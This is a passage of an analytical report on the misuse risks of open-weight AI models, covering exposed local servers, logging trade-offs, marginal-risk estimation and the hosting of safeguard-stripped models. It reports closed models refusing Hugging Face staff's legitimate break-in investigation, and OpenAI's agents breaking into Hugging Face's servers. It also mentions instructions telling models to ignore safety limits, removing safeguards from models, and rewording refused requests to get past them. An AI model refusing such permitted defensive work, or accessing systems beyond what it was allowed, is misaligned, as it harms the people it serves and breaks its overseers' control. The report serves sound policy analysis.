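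Internet scans can find some locally run models in use. Ollama is free software for running models on one's own hardware. By default, only the same machine can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, often without a password. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for these open servers for 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Many were online only briefly, and 36% were seen just once. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

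The researchers could see which models the servers offered and, in some cases, the standing instructions their owners wrote. At least 201 servers used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety limits. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the instructions were visible for about a quarter of the models, and that 7.5% of these could enable harmful activity. The 7.5% figure is a judgment about what the instructions would permit, since the researchers did not see what people asked. It also doesn't apply to local models in general, because a correctly configured local copy doesn't appear in a scan, and someone who is careful to hide a crime is unlikely to leave a server open to strangers.

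Finding a server doesn't necessarily identify the person using it, either. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. Even when investigators can find the owner, a stranger may have sent the harmful requests. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a one-day scan by the security company Rapid7 in November 2026. The scan found 7,675 open servers, of which 4,209 (54.8%) showed signs of access by outsiders, such as models loaded from an unfamiliar address. Rapid7's total is not comparable with the 175,108, which accumulated over most of a year.

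Finally, police can examine a seized device. They may find the model, saved conversations and anything the person made with it, which can be enough to reconstruct a case. But they need a suspect first, and deletion or encryption can prevent them from recovering the evidence. Seized devices also can't show how common a harm is, because they come only from people the police already had reason to investigate.

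### Search, hosted models, third-party hosts and local copies compared

| | Web search | Hosted model | Third-party host | Local copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the record | The search company | The provider | The host, but not the model's developer | The user, if the software saves it |
| Spotting patterns across users | Possible across all searches | Possible across all accounts with stored content | Possible only among that host's customers | Not possible |
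| Reconstructing one case | From the company's records or the user's device | From the provider's records or the user's device | From the host's records, if it keeps any | Only from the device |
| Measuring how common a harm is | The company can count searches, and outsiders can test results | The provider can estimate it, and outsiders can test replies | Each host can estimate its own share | Outsiders can test the model but can't count its uses |
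| Checking that a fix worked | Outsiders can repeat their searches | The provider can compare real conversations before and after | Each host can check its own service | Outsiders can test a new version but can't tell who has installed it |

Someone can divide a project among several third-party hosts so that none of them sees the whole, and the model's developer may not learn about any of it. A developer that offers a hosted version of its open-weight model can study how its own customers use it, but people who run the model locally may use it differently, especially if they do so to avoid leaving records.

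### Unread logs and false alarms

A log is useful only if someone reads it and acts on it. According to the complaint in *Raine*, the warnings were already in OpenAI's systems. Anthropic acknowledges a similar failure with accounts linked to a Chinese security service, one of which used Claude to help with surveillance over many sessions before anyone intervened.

Records can also be missing or misleading. Providers delete old conversations to protect their users, so the relevant ones may be gone before anyone knows about a crime. Under a zero-data-retention arrangement, the provider never stores conversations. Resellers hide who is asking, and a determined user can give false reasons or divide a project into parts that look harmless.

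Most of the people a provider investigates based on its logs may be innocent. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 10 of whom are planning serious harm, and a detector catches nearly all of the 10 but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 innocent users, so only about 1% of the flagged users would be real cases.

The same detector does much better when the problem is more common. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is right, a million users would include about 1,500 whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning.

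| Real cases per million users | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,500 | About 1,500 | About 1,000 | 60% |

Logs are therefore better suited to finding people in distress than to finding a rare would-be terrorist. A false alarm does little harm if it makes a chatbot offer the number of a crisis line, but it can do serious harm if it leads to a banned account or a visit from the police.

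A provider can reduce false alarms with a second check. If that check cleared 98% of the 1,000 innocent users and kept all 10 real cases, a third of the 30 users still flagged would be real cases. But in a second check, a person or another program usually reads more of each user's conversations, including those of the 980 people cleared.

Anthropic's search for biological misuse had a similar result. McPhillips reported for CNN that the company reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 distinct research efforts. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as describing most of them as "ordinary civilian science". The search covered only activity associated with the state institutions of rival countries, where Anthropic had more reason for concern than among users in general.

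Keyword warrants affect innocent people in the same way. To find eight accounts in the Denver case, Google had to search the records of vast numbers of people who had nothing to do with the fire. Anyone who had looked up the address to visit a friend or check a house price could have been among the eight.

### The privacy case for local use

For many people, the lack of logs is a reason to run a model locally. A conversation with a chatbot can contain a medical history, a legal problem, a journalist's source or a plan to leave a violent partner. If a company stores it, the user depends on that company's security, employees and future owners to keep it private.

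The user also depends on the courts, which can stop a provider from deleting conversations it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, and the users were not parties to the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

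Privacy matters more when the government is the danger. Anthropic describes Chinese and Iranian agencies that compiled files on dissidents, exiles and religious minorities. The Malian system drew on call records, text messages and state registries that already existed for other purposes. Dissidents in such countries have good reason to avoid creating another record of their private thoughts, even one held by a well-meaning foreign company.

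One reply is that secrecy also protects people who harm others. A child whose likeness appears in abuse imagery does not benefit from the secrecy of the device used to make it. But this reply is a weak argument against privacy for someone who only wants to talk about depression.

Local use is also less private than many people assume. Someone who finds an open server may be able to send it requests, and SentinelLABS warns that if the owner has connected the model to a collection of documents, a stranger could ask for a summary of them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* that Censys found a 63% increase in exposed AI infrastructure in nine months. A clinic that sets up a local model badly could put its patients' privacy at greater risk than if it had used a well-run hosted service. Careful configuration can reduce this risk, and a model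 on a laptop with no outside connection does not have it.

Protecting privacy doesn't require giving up all four uses of logs. A provider can estimate how common suicidal conversations are, or check whether an update helped, from a small sample without names, and then delete the sample. It can keep identifiable records for a short time and require a specific warrant before giving them to the police. Even under zero data retention, filters can check each request as it arrives. When a model runs locally, the developer doesn't get even the anonymous statistics. The software could offer to send the developer anonymous counts, but anyone with something to hide would decline, so the counts would leave out the people it matters most to count.

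These compromises have weaknesses too. The platform that served the virologists used zero data retention to hide their work, and a hospital might use the same arrangement to protect its patients. A provider can tell the two apart only by checking who its customers are, which means collecting information that some of them would prefer not to give. Users also have to trust the provider to delete what it promises to delete. Someone with a local copy doesn't have to trust anyone, and a provider's promise is not an adequate substitute for that when a person's safety depends on secrecy.

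## How much harm open release adds

Researchers try to estimate a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A complete count of the harm people do with a released model wouldn't settle whether the release was a mistake, because some of those people would have done the same harm with a search engine, a hosted chatbot or an older downloaded model. Nobody can make such a count anyway, because nobody keeps central records of local use.

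### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for making such estimates. The 25 authors were mostly academics, but some worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They recommend six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
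2. Establish how much of this misuse happens without open-weight models.
3. Establish what already protects people from it, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those protections.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against any new risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Only the studies of voice-cloning scams and CSAM covered every step at least in part. The other five could still be correct about the dangers they described, but they could not show on their own that open release had increased those dangers.

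The missing steps help explain why researchers disagreed sharply. One team could show that an open-weight model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another could point out that the same information was on the internet. Both were right, but neither had measured how much more an attacker could do with the model.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method themselves to two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned model could depict a specific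 person and was much easier for a novice to use.

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) used similar reasoning to recommend that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict the weights of systems then available. It left open the possibility of restrictions on later models. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology and from open-weight models already in circulation.

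That conclusion applied to the models of 2024 and provides little information about those of 2026. NTIA itself warned that research on released models could provide only limited evidence about future ones. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a dangerous model might therefore arrive only after the model had been released.

### A formula and its baseline

A simple formula makes the comparison explicit:

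added harm = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S* − *D*

Here *N* is the number of ill-intentioned users, *p*₁ is each user's chance of success with the release, *p*₀ is the chance without it, *S* is the harm done by each success, and *D* is the harm that defenders avert because of the release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more detailed version of this approach, in which researchers first estimate the risk without language models from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgment, and then estimate how much risk the models add.

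Suppose 100 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and a new model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The expected number of successes rises from 1 to 1.5, so the release adds 0.5. If existing tools already gave each person a 1.4% chance, the release adds only 0.1. The added harm therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which is the situation the release is compared with. The numbers in this example, like those in the table, are invented.

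| Baseline | Chance without the release | Chance with it | Extra successes among 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| Hosted models, with their safeguards | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Older open-weight models | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1 |

Someone who can't get the new model may still use any of the other tools. A developer deciding whether to release one model should therefore compare it with the best tool that an attacker would realistically use instead, which in this example is an older open-weight model. Comparing it with web search measures how much AI has added altogether. A critic and a developer can both calculate correctly and still quote 0.5 and 0.1 for the same model.

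How much harm open release adds, compared with hosting a model, also depends on how well hosts moderate. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, since people can get around its safeguards too. If a hosted model helps almost anyone who rewords a refused request, publishing the weights of a similar model adds less harm than it would if the hosted model's safeguards worked.

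Changing baselines halfway through the calculation can make the result look better. Suppose that each success does 10 units of harm and that defenders with the new model avert 4 units more than they could with web search alone. Measured against web search, the release adds 5 units of harm and averts 4, for a net increase of 1. Measured against older open-weight models, the added harm falls to 1 unit, but defenders have those older models too, so the harm they newly avert must also be less than 4 units. Subtracting the full 4 from 1 would make a harmful release look beneficial.

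The formula also assumes that a release doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. Some people may avoid a hosted model because it keeps logs, but try once they can work unobserved. If a release raised the number of attackers from 100 to 150 and their chance of success from 1.4% to 1.5%, it would add 0.85 successes instead of 0.1. Most of the added harm would then come from the loss of deterrence rather than the model's greater ability. For the largest models, the cost of hardware limits how many people can try. Tse and colleagues expect the risk to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such a model takes considerable computing power and skill.

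Percentage increases can also mislead. The rise from 1% to 1.5% is a 50% increase in an attacker's chance of success, but it means only one extra success for every 200 attackers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms for this reason. The same percentage rise would mean far more extra deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. But if a single success could start a pandemic, even an average of 0.1 extra successes would add enormous expected harm.

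### The ratchet objection

Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises attackers' chance of success by no more than three percentage points over the best model already available. Five developers publish models in turn, and each model raises the chance by two points over the one before it. All five releases are permitted, but together they raise the chance by ten points. If the chance started at 1%, the expected number of successes among 100 attackers rises from one to eleven.

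Each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Published weights can't be recalled, so this baseline can rise but not fall. Providers can lower the baseline for hosted models by tightening safeguards or withdrawing a model.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to judge open-weight releases only against earlier ones. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer could pass any such test by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each added 1% to the risk in a month, the total would grow by about 10%, even though no single company's addition looked serious. The post compares relying on such a test to accepting a careless virus laboratory because a second, equally careless one has opened.

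The objection applies to existing company policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) examines these policies. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's, for example, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The least careful developer could then set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline asking to lower its safety measures because a competitor had more fatal accidents.

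Companies reply that they can't remove a danger that someone else's release has already created. If attackers can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding a second one deprives legitimate users of it and may protect nobody. OpenAI promised to relax its safeguards in response to another developer's release only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the other developer. The last promise would achieve little for an open-weight release, because users can remove most of the safeguards that would make one model more protective than another.

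Williams and colleagues accept the basic reasoning but point out that a second dangerous model adds misuse risk unless attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. A little-known model that is hard to run may help few people until a famous company publishes a similar one that runs on a laptop. Attackers may also accomplish more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

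The reply is even weaker for harm to people with no bad intentions. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a second chatbot with the same fault still endangers its own users. The formula above omits these cases because it counts only ill-intentioned users. Estimating the effect on self-harm would require knowing how many vulnerable people use the model and how much worse or better they fare than they would have without it.

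Another reply is that the ratchet objection concerns the choice of baseline, not marginal risk itself. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline that includes the riskiest AI models already available from one fixed before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023. Against the fixed baseline, the fifth release in the example shows an increase of ten points, not two. The paper found that developers used baselines inconsistently. It recommends that they state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

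A fixed baseline is a good answer to the ratchet, but it creates another problem. Suppose society decides it can tolerate ten added points, and five releases have each added two. The regulator must then refuse a sixth model that would add only half a point, and refusing it would not remove the ten points already added. A fixed baseline is therefore most useful early on, when a regulator can still see the limit approaching and slow the releases.

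People can also improve their defences between releases, which is the reason for Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step. Targets might therefore be better protected when the fifth model in the series is released than when the first was. This could offset some of the ten points, but only where defences improve as fast as models do, and an analyst would need evidence of that before subtracting anything.

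A reader of *Marginal risk is BS* raised a more technical problem. In the reader's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and there is a 90% chance that the first such AI is not safe. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three points. The post's author accepted that adding up each developer's share can overstate marginal risk when one disaster is enough to kill everyone. But the example also shows that a marginal figure can badly mislead, because each of the three developers could truthfully call its own contribution small.

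A small marginal risk is by itself a poor reason to publish a model. NTIA wrote in 2024 that its approach did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems already existed. A developer needs to compare its model with current tools to learn what withholding it would achieve, and regulators need a fixed baseline to see how risk changes over a series of releases.

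### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The hosted baseline depends partly on how good the best closed models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at three months and 7 points.

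The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 analysis in which GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a version of the index for cyber tasks, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

These are averages over standard tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, notes that such tests run each model in a simple, uniform setup, whereas developers train their models to work inside particular coding products. *How far behind are open models* puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind in a single comparison. An overall score is also weak evidence of whether a model could help with a weapon, since two models with the same score may have quite different knowledge of biology.

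If the lag is about four to seven months, a company that keeps its best model on its servers can't expect to keep the ability scarce for long. People who favour closed models can treat the lag as time for software companies to fix the flaws that the newest models can find. Or they can argue that one company's restraint achieves too little and that only a rule binding every developer would work.

How much an open release adds over hosted models depends partly on the hosted models' safeguards. If those are weak, supporters of open release have a good argument that a small gap in ability limits what a release adds. If they are strong, an attacker may gain far more from a slightly less capable model that never refuses than from a better one that does. The short lag also makes it harder to argue that open-weight models are harmless because they are behind, since they may match today's best closed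 models within the year.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is probably most useful to people who want tests to decide whether a model is released. NTIA's difficulty was that evidence of danger might arrive only after release. Tests of a new closed model, and its provider's records of misuse, now give some advance warning of what open-weight models will be able to do several months later. A government could use that time to decide which abilities would make a release unacceptable. The warning would be less reliable if an open-weight model took the lead in a dangerous subject. Zhang reports that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, took the lead in searching and browsing the web in January 2026.

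Hardware requirements delay unmoderated use only slightly longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor match the best models' performance within a year or less. If a third-party host moderates a large open-weight model, that moderation may therefore restrict users for only about a year before they can run a similarly capable model at home.

### Attackers and defenders

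The last term in the formula, the harm that defenders avert, could in principle be large enough to make the result negative, meaning that open release reduces harm overall. The companies behind the July 2026 letter in support of open weights expect this, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers.

Their case is strongest in computer security. Tse and colleagues write that defenders can run open-weight models on their own systems to look for flaws and respond to attacks, so they work faster and depend less on a few providers. A team investigating a break-in may need to analyse malicious code or reconstruct how an exploit worked. Its requests can look much like an attacker's, and Kapoor and colleagues note that providers find it hard to tell legitimate searches for flaws from criminal ones. A hosted model strict enough to stop most attackers will therefore probably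 refuse some defenders too. With a local copy, the team can work without waiting for approval or sending stolen data to another company.

Attackers benefit from the same freedom. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates. A published fix reveals where the flaw is, so a fast attacker can exploit it before most people are protected.

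This result makes Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for automated searches seem out of date, although turning a known fix into an attack is a slightly different task. It doesn't show how much the open weights added, because Epoch AI's summary doesn't cover whether a hosted model would have done the same work or refused. It also suggests that software companies might defend against such attacks by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

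Zhang doubts that defenders will benefit more overall. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to guard against every attack. AI tools also make mistakes, so an organisation that runs a hospital or a power grid can't trust them as readily as a criminal who loses little when an attempt fails. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more, because they have better access to their own systems and can monitor them continuously. Each argument may be correct for different organisations, since a large technology company can afford to check its systems constantly and a small town council can't.

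Defenders don't necessarily need public weights, either. A developer can give selected security teams early access, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, so they can fix flaws before attackers have the model. The added benefit of public release then goes mainly to defenders the developer didn't select, including small organisations and those in countries it doesn't serve. These groups may have the weakest protection, so they could still benefit a lot.

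Biology is different because defences take much longer to reach people. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a few days, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered. This delay is central to Amodei's argument that biology favours attackers, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as evidence of it. Open-weight models might well help vaccine researchers, but most of that help would come after an attack had done its damage.

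How much a model would help a biological attacker is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not give people significantly better access to the necessary information than the internet did. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials and practical skill. But those studies tested models that are now old, and in February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

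This doesn't show that any open-weight model has raised the chance of a biological attack. But if a model did raise it, defenders could do little to offset the harm in time. So the claim that openness helps defenders is plausible for software but weak for biology, and evidence about one can't settle the question for the other. Amodei's proposal to test for each danger separately therefore makes sense, whatever interest his company has in the outcome.

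### Where open models are already the baseline

Marginal risk is hardest to apply to CSAM. Offenders already have open-weight image models that can produce it, including versions customized for the purpose. Another image model might appear to add almost no risk, because a committed offender's chance of success is already close to 100%.

That result arises partly because the formula treats success as all or nothing. This is reasonable for a biological attack, but an offender with an image model can succeed thousands of times, so the harm also depends on how many images they make, how realistic the images are, whom they depict and how many other people start making them. A release that made production twice as fast or allowed longer videos could add a great deal of harm without changing the chance of success. For example, the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos rose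 steeply in 2025, long after tools for making still images became available, though nobody knows how much open-weight models contributed.

A better estimate would multiply the number of additional images by the harm each one does, then add the harm done by people who would not otherwise have taken part. This would still omit the effect on the police. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI-generated material may overwhelm law enforcement resources. Each realistic synthetic image can take police time away from searching for a child who is being abused now, so the harm per image may rise as the number of images grows. The estimate would subtract little for defensive uses, since an image model gives defenders no obvious way to prevent this abuse.

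The choice of baseline also raises a moral problem. Open-weight image models have added a great deal of harm compared with the photo-editing software of 2020. The next model may add little beyond last year's open-weight models, but only because earlier releases did so much harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have become ill even without working in its mine. Some courts would still hold every company liable, and Williams and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning might apply when several models contribute to sexual images of one person.

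The framework is still useful for deciding where to intervene. Many image models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so by 2024 Kapoor and colleagues had concluded that preventing their spread was generally not feasible. But they thought it feasible and warranted to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to make sexual images of people without their consent.

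## What hosting sites and laws can still control

Kapoor and colleagues recommend cracking down on distribution, which depends on organisations other than the developer. Most people get a model's weights from a website. They may then run the model on another company's server or through an app, and post the results on a social platform. Each of these companies can intervene, and criminal law applies to the user throughout.

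### How many altered models are on offer

Counts of models without their original safeguards range from a few thousand to 29,000 because they measure different things. In May 2026, WXXI News published figures from NCITE, a US research consortium that studies terrorism with support from the Department of Homeland Security. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a slightly later figure. The largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, and appears in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation republished by The Irish Times, adds claims by the maker of one tool for removing refusals.

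| Count | Date | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 2024 | Models on Hugging Face altered with one common technique | NCITE |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | The same | NCITE |
| Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models on Hugging Face with any of three labels for missing safeguards | Stokel-Walker |
| Over 29,000 | September 2026 | Hugging Face pages that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards | Tech Against Terrorism |
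| Over 3,500 | 2025 to 2026 | Models made with one tool | The tool maker's own claim |
| 13 million | 2025 to 2026 | Downloads of models made with that tool | The tool maker's own claim |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, and they show a tenfold rise in about two years. Tech Against Terrorism searched more broadly, and several pages can offer the same model, so its figure of 29,000 doesn't mean that the number quadrupled over the summer of 2026. The tool maker's figures work out to about 3,700 downloads per model, but he has an interest in showing that his tool is popular.

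Tech Against Terrorism found that altered versions of popular open-weight models appear less than three days after release. A hosting site that waits for complaints will usually act after people have started downloading them.

### Hugging Face's policy and its practice

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models. Its content policy forbids sexual content involving minors, sexual content "created without explicit consent", and models designed to break into computers, disrupt them or write malicious code. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, before people upload anything, they must also take steps to reduce the risk that others will use it to generate harmful material. The company can remove uploads and suspend accounts.

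None of these rules plainly forbids a model just because someone has removed its refusals. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean it was designed for attacks. The uploader's own description therefore matters a great deal.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of a leading Chinese model that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the uploader still offered another altered version of the same model, which anyone could download after accepting some conditions. Other people's models advertised for cyberattacks were still available too. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

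A rule based on advertised purpose is easy to apply but easy to avoid, because an uploader can delete the word "offensive" without changing the model's weights. A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to avoid, but it would require Hugging Face to test thousands of models and might catch some that security teams use for defence.

The policy is much clearer about sexual deepfakes, but enforcement has been patchy there too. In July 2025, Transformer, a publication about AI, sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of teenage celebrities. The company removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Eleven months later, Transformer found more than a dozen similar tools from one user, aimed at people in and around American politics. Its *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former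 Trump cabinet official* (2026) adds that most of the users identified the year before still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their uploads were gone.

The reporting process may discourage the people with the most reason to use it. When someone reports a model's page, Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to its *Moderation* page. If a woman reports a tool for making sexual images of her, the public complaint could lead more people to it.

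Hugging Face can act on a large scale when content is clearly harmful. In late 2026, the security company JFrog found 3,501 pages on the site that tricked visitors into installing password-stealing software. Hugging Face disabled the pages after JFrog reported them, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Altered models are therefore difficult to control partly because the site must decide which ones to remove, a judgment that malware doesn't require.

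### Lawful uses of altered models

Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that people should not equate an altered model with a harmful one. As an example, he described how Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Staff asked advanced closed models for help, but the models misclassified the requests as an attack and refused, so the staff turned to Chinese open-weight models. This is a good argument for models that refuse less, but it doesn't show that the investigators needed altered models, because CBS News describes the ones they used only as open-weight.

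Other uses depend more directly on removing refusals. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, told NPR that altered models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Researchers who study how refusal works, or how well a safeguard resists tampering, also have to make altered models and may need to share them.

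The maker of the refusal-removing tool objects more broadly that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable for everyone else, and that restricting altered models would leave them in the hands of the powerful. This repeats the freedom argument for open weights and has the same limits.

Tech Against Terrorism wants public sites to prohibit models stripped of their safeguards. It tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. Unaltered open-weight models did about as well as closed ones, but every stripped model failed. One small Llama model's score fell from about 97 out of 100 to about 3 after it was altered. The score measures whether a model supplies what the user asked for, not whether the user could carry it out. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.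 The results are strong evidence that stripped models comply with such requests, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks a ban would prevent.

A hosting site could also keep altered models available but check who downloads them. Police forces and university laboratories could prove their identity fairly easily. Hobbyists and people who want privacy would lose out, and a vetted user could still pass the file on. Merely asking users to accept conditions, as one of the uploaders does, keeps out almost nobody.

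### What removal achieves

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, another large site for sharing image models banned those that depicted real people and deleted at least 50,000. The site had announced the ban in advance, which gave users time to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had organised to do this and had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face by July.

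The 5,000 are about a tenth of the deleted models. The ban did not necessarily eliminate the other nine tenths, since people may have kept private copies or uploaded them elsewhere. But every deleted model that nobody re-uploaded became harder for newcomers to find.

Even if every site deleted every altered model, people could make new ones. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from a Meta model in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. GitHub, where the tool's code is available, forbids content that directly supports unlawful attacks. But it allows code that people could use to develop malware because it considers such code educational and useful to security researchers. The tool's maker told NPR that he was preparing to keep it available in case hosting sites stopped accepting altered models.

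Removal therefore does little to stop a determined criminal. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such people could remove safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between this and offering finished models to everyone. Many casual users depend on finished models. They may look for one out of curiosity or anger and give up if the first search finds nothing. A major site also gives an altered model a search listing, a page of examples and often a version to try in the browser, all of which a file exchanged in a private chat lacks. Nobody has measured how many people removal deters, so its benefit is plausible but its size is unknown.

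Some sites require evidence of misuse before they remove a model, but a site that only supplies the weights will rarely see such evidence. In 2024, IEEE Spectrum asked one of these sites about an older image model trained on data that had contained CSAM. A spokesperson replied that the company would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse.

### Companies that run models for others

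A company that runs a model for other people handles every request, so it can moderate in ways that a download site can't. Hugging Face both offers models for download and runs them. Its Spaces feature lets people use a model in a web browser, without downloading anything or owning a powerful computer.

In June 2026, the research group AI Forensics tested nine prominent image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid harming anyone. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven undressed her in response to one simple request. The group also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces. Senator Maggie Hassan noted in a letter to the company that only 3% showed any sign of checking the output and none checked the requests or uploaded pictures (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

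To find out what people ask for, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which it did not advertise as sexual. It could count the requests only because it was running the tools. Of all the requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and nearly 7% involved a minor. These figures cover only a few Spaces and may not apply to the whole site.

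Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards among developers of image-editing tools, but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce sexual images of a person without their consent. Both could be right, because scanning every picture made by thousands of independently built tools is a much larger job than testing each tool once and suspending those that fail. The prototype shows that Hugging Face could do more than wait for complaints.

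Hassan asked the company to explain who is responsible for preventing misuse: Hugging Face, the person who set up the Space, the model's developer or another service provider. When several parties could add a filter, each may expect another to do it. The developer of an open-weight model is the worst placed of the four to add one, because it may not know that the Space exists.

Stricter hosting would push some people to run models locally, but it would still stop those who lack the hardware or skill to do so. With image-editing tools, this would protect the people in the pictures from many casual users.

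### App stores, payment companies and social platforms

An app store can reject an app or threaten to remove it, as Apple did with Grok. This works best against an app with one obvious purpose, such as undressing people in photographs. It works less well against a general app for running open-weight models on a phone, because the user chooses the weights after the store has reviewed the app. On most personal computers, people can install software without using an app store.

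Payment companies have similar power over businesses. The ban of May 2025 shows they can change a large site's policy without a new law. But they are not accountable to the people who use the models, they may also object to lawful material, and they have no power over volunteers who share files for free.

Social platforms can remove AI-generated content regardless of which model produced it. According to Lawfare, X's rules ban CSAM and nonconsensual intimate images, even when they are computer-generated. Yet Grok, which belongs to the same corporate group, produced such images and made them easy to repost on X. Lawfare adds that experts had expected most of this material to come from open models and spread through underground or encrypted chats, where moderators would be unlikely to see it.

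Moderation at this stage also works better for some harms than for others. A new synthetic image won't match any list of known abuse images, though other software may recognise it. A text model's answer to a suicidal person normally stays on that person's screen, so no platform has the chance to remove it.

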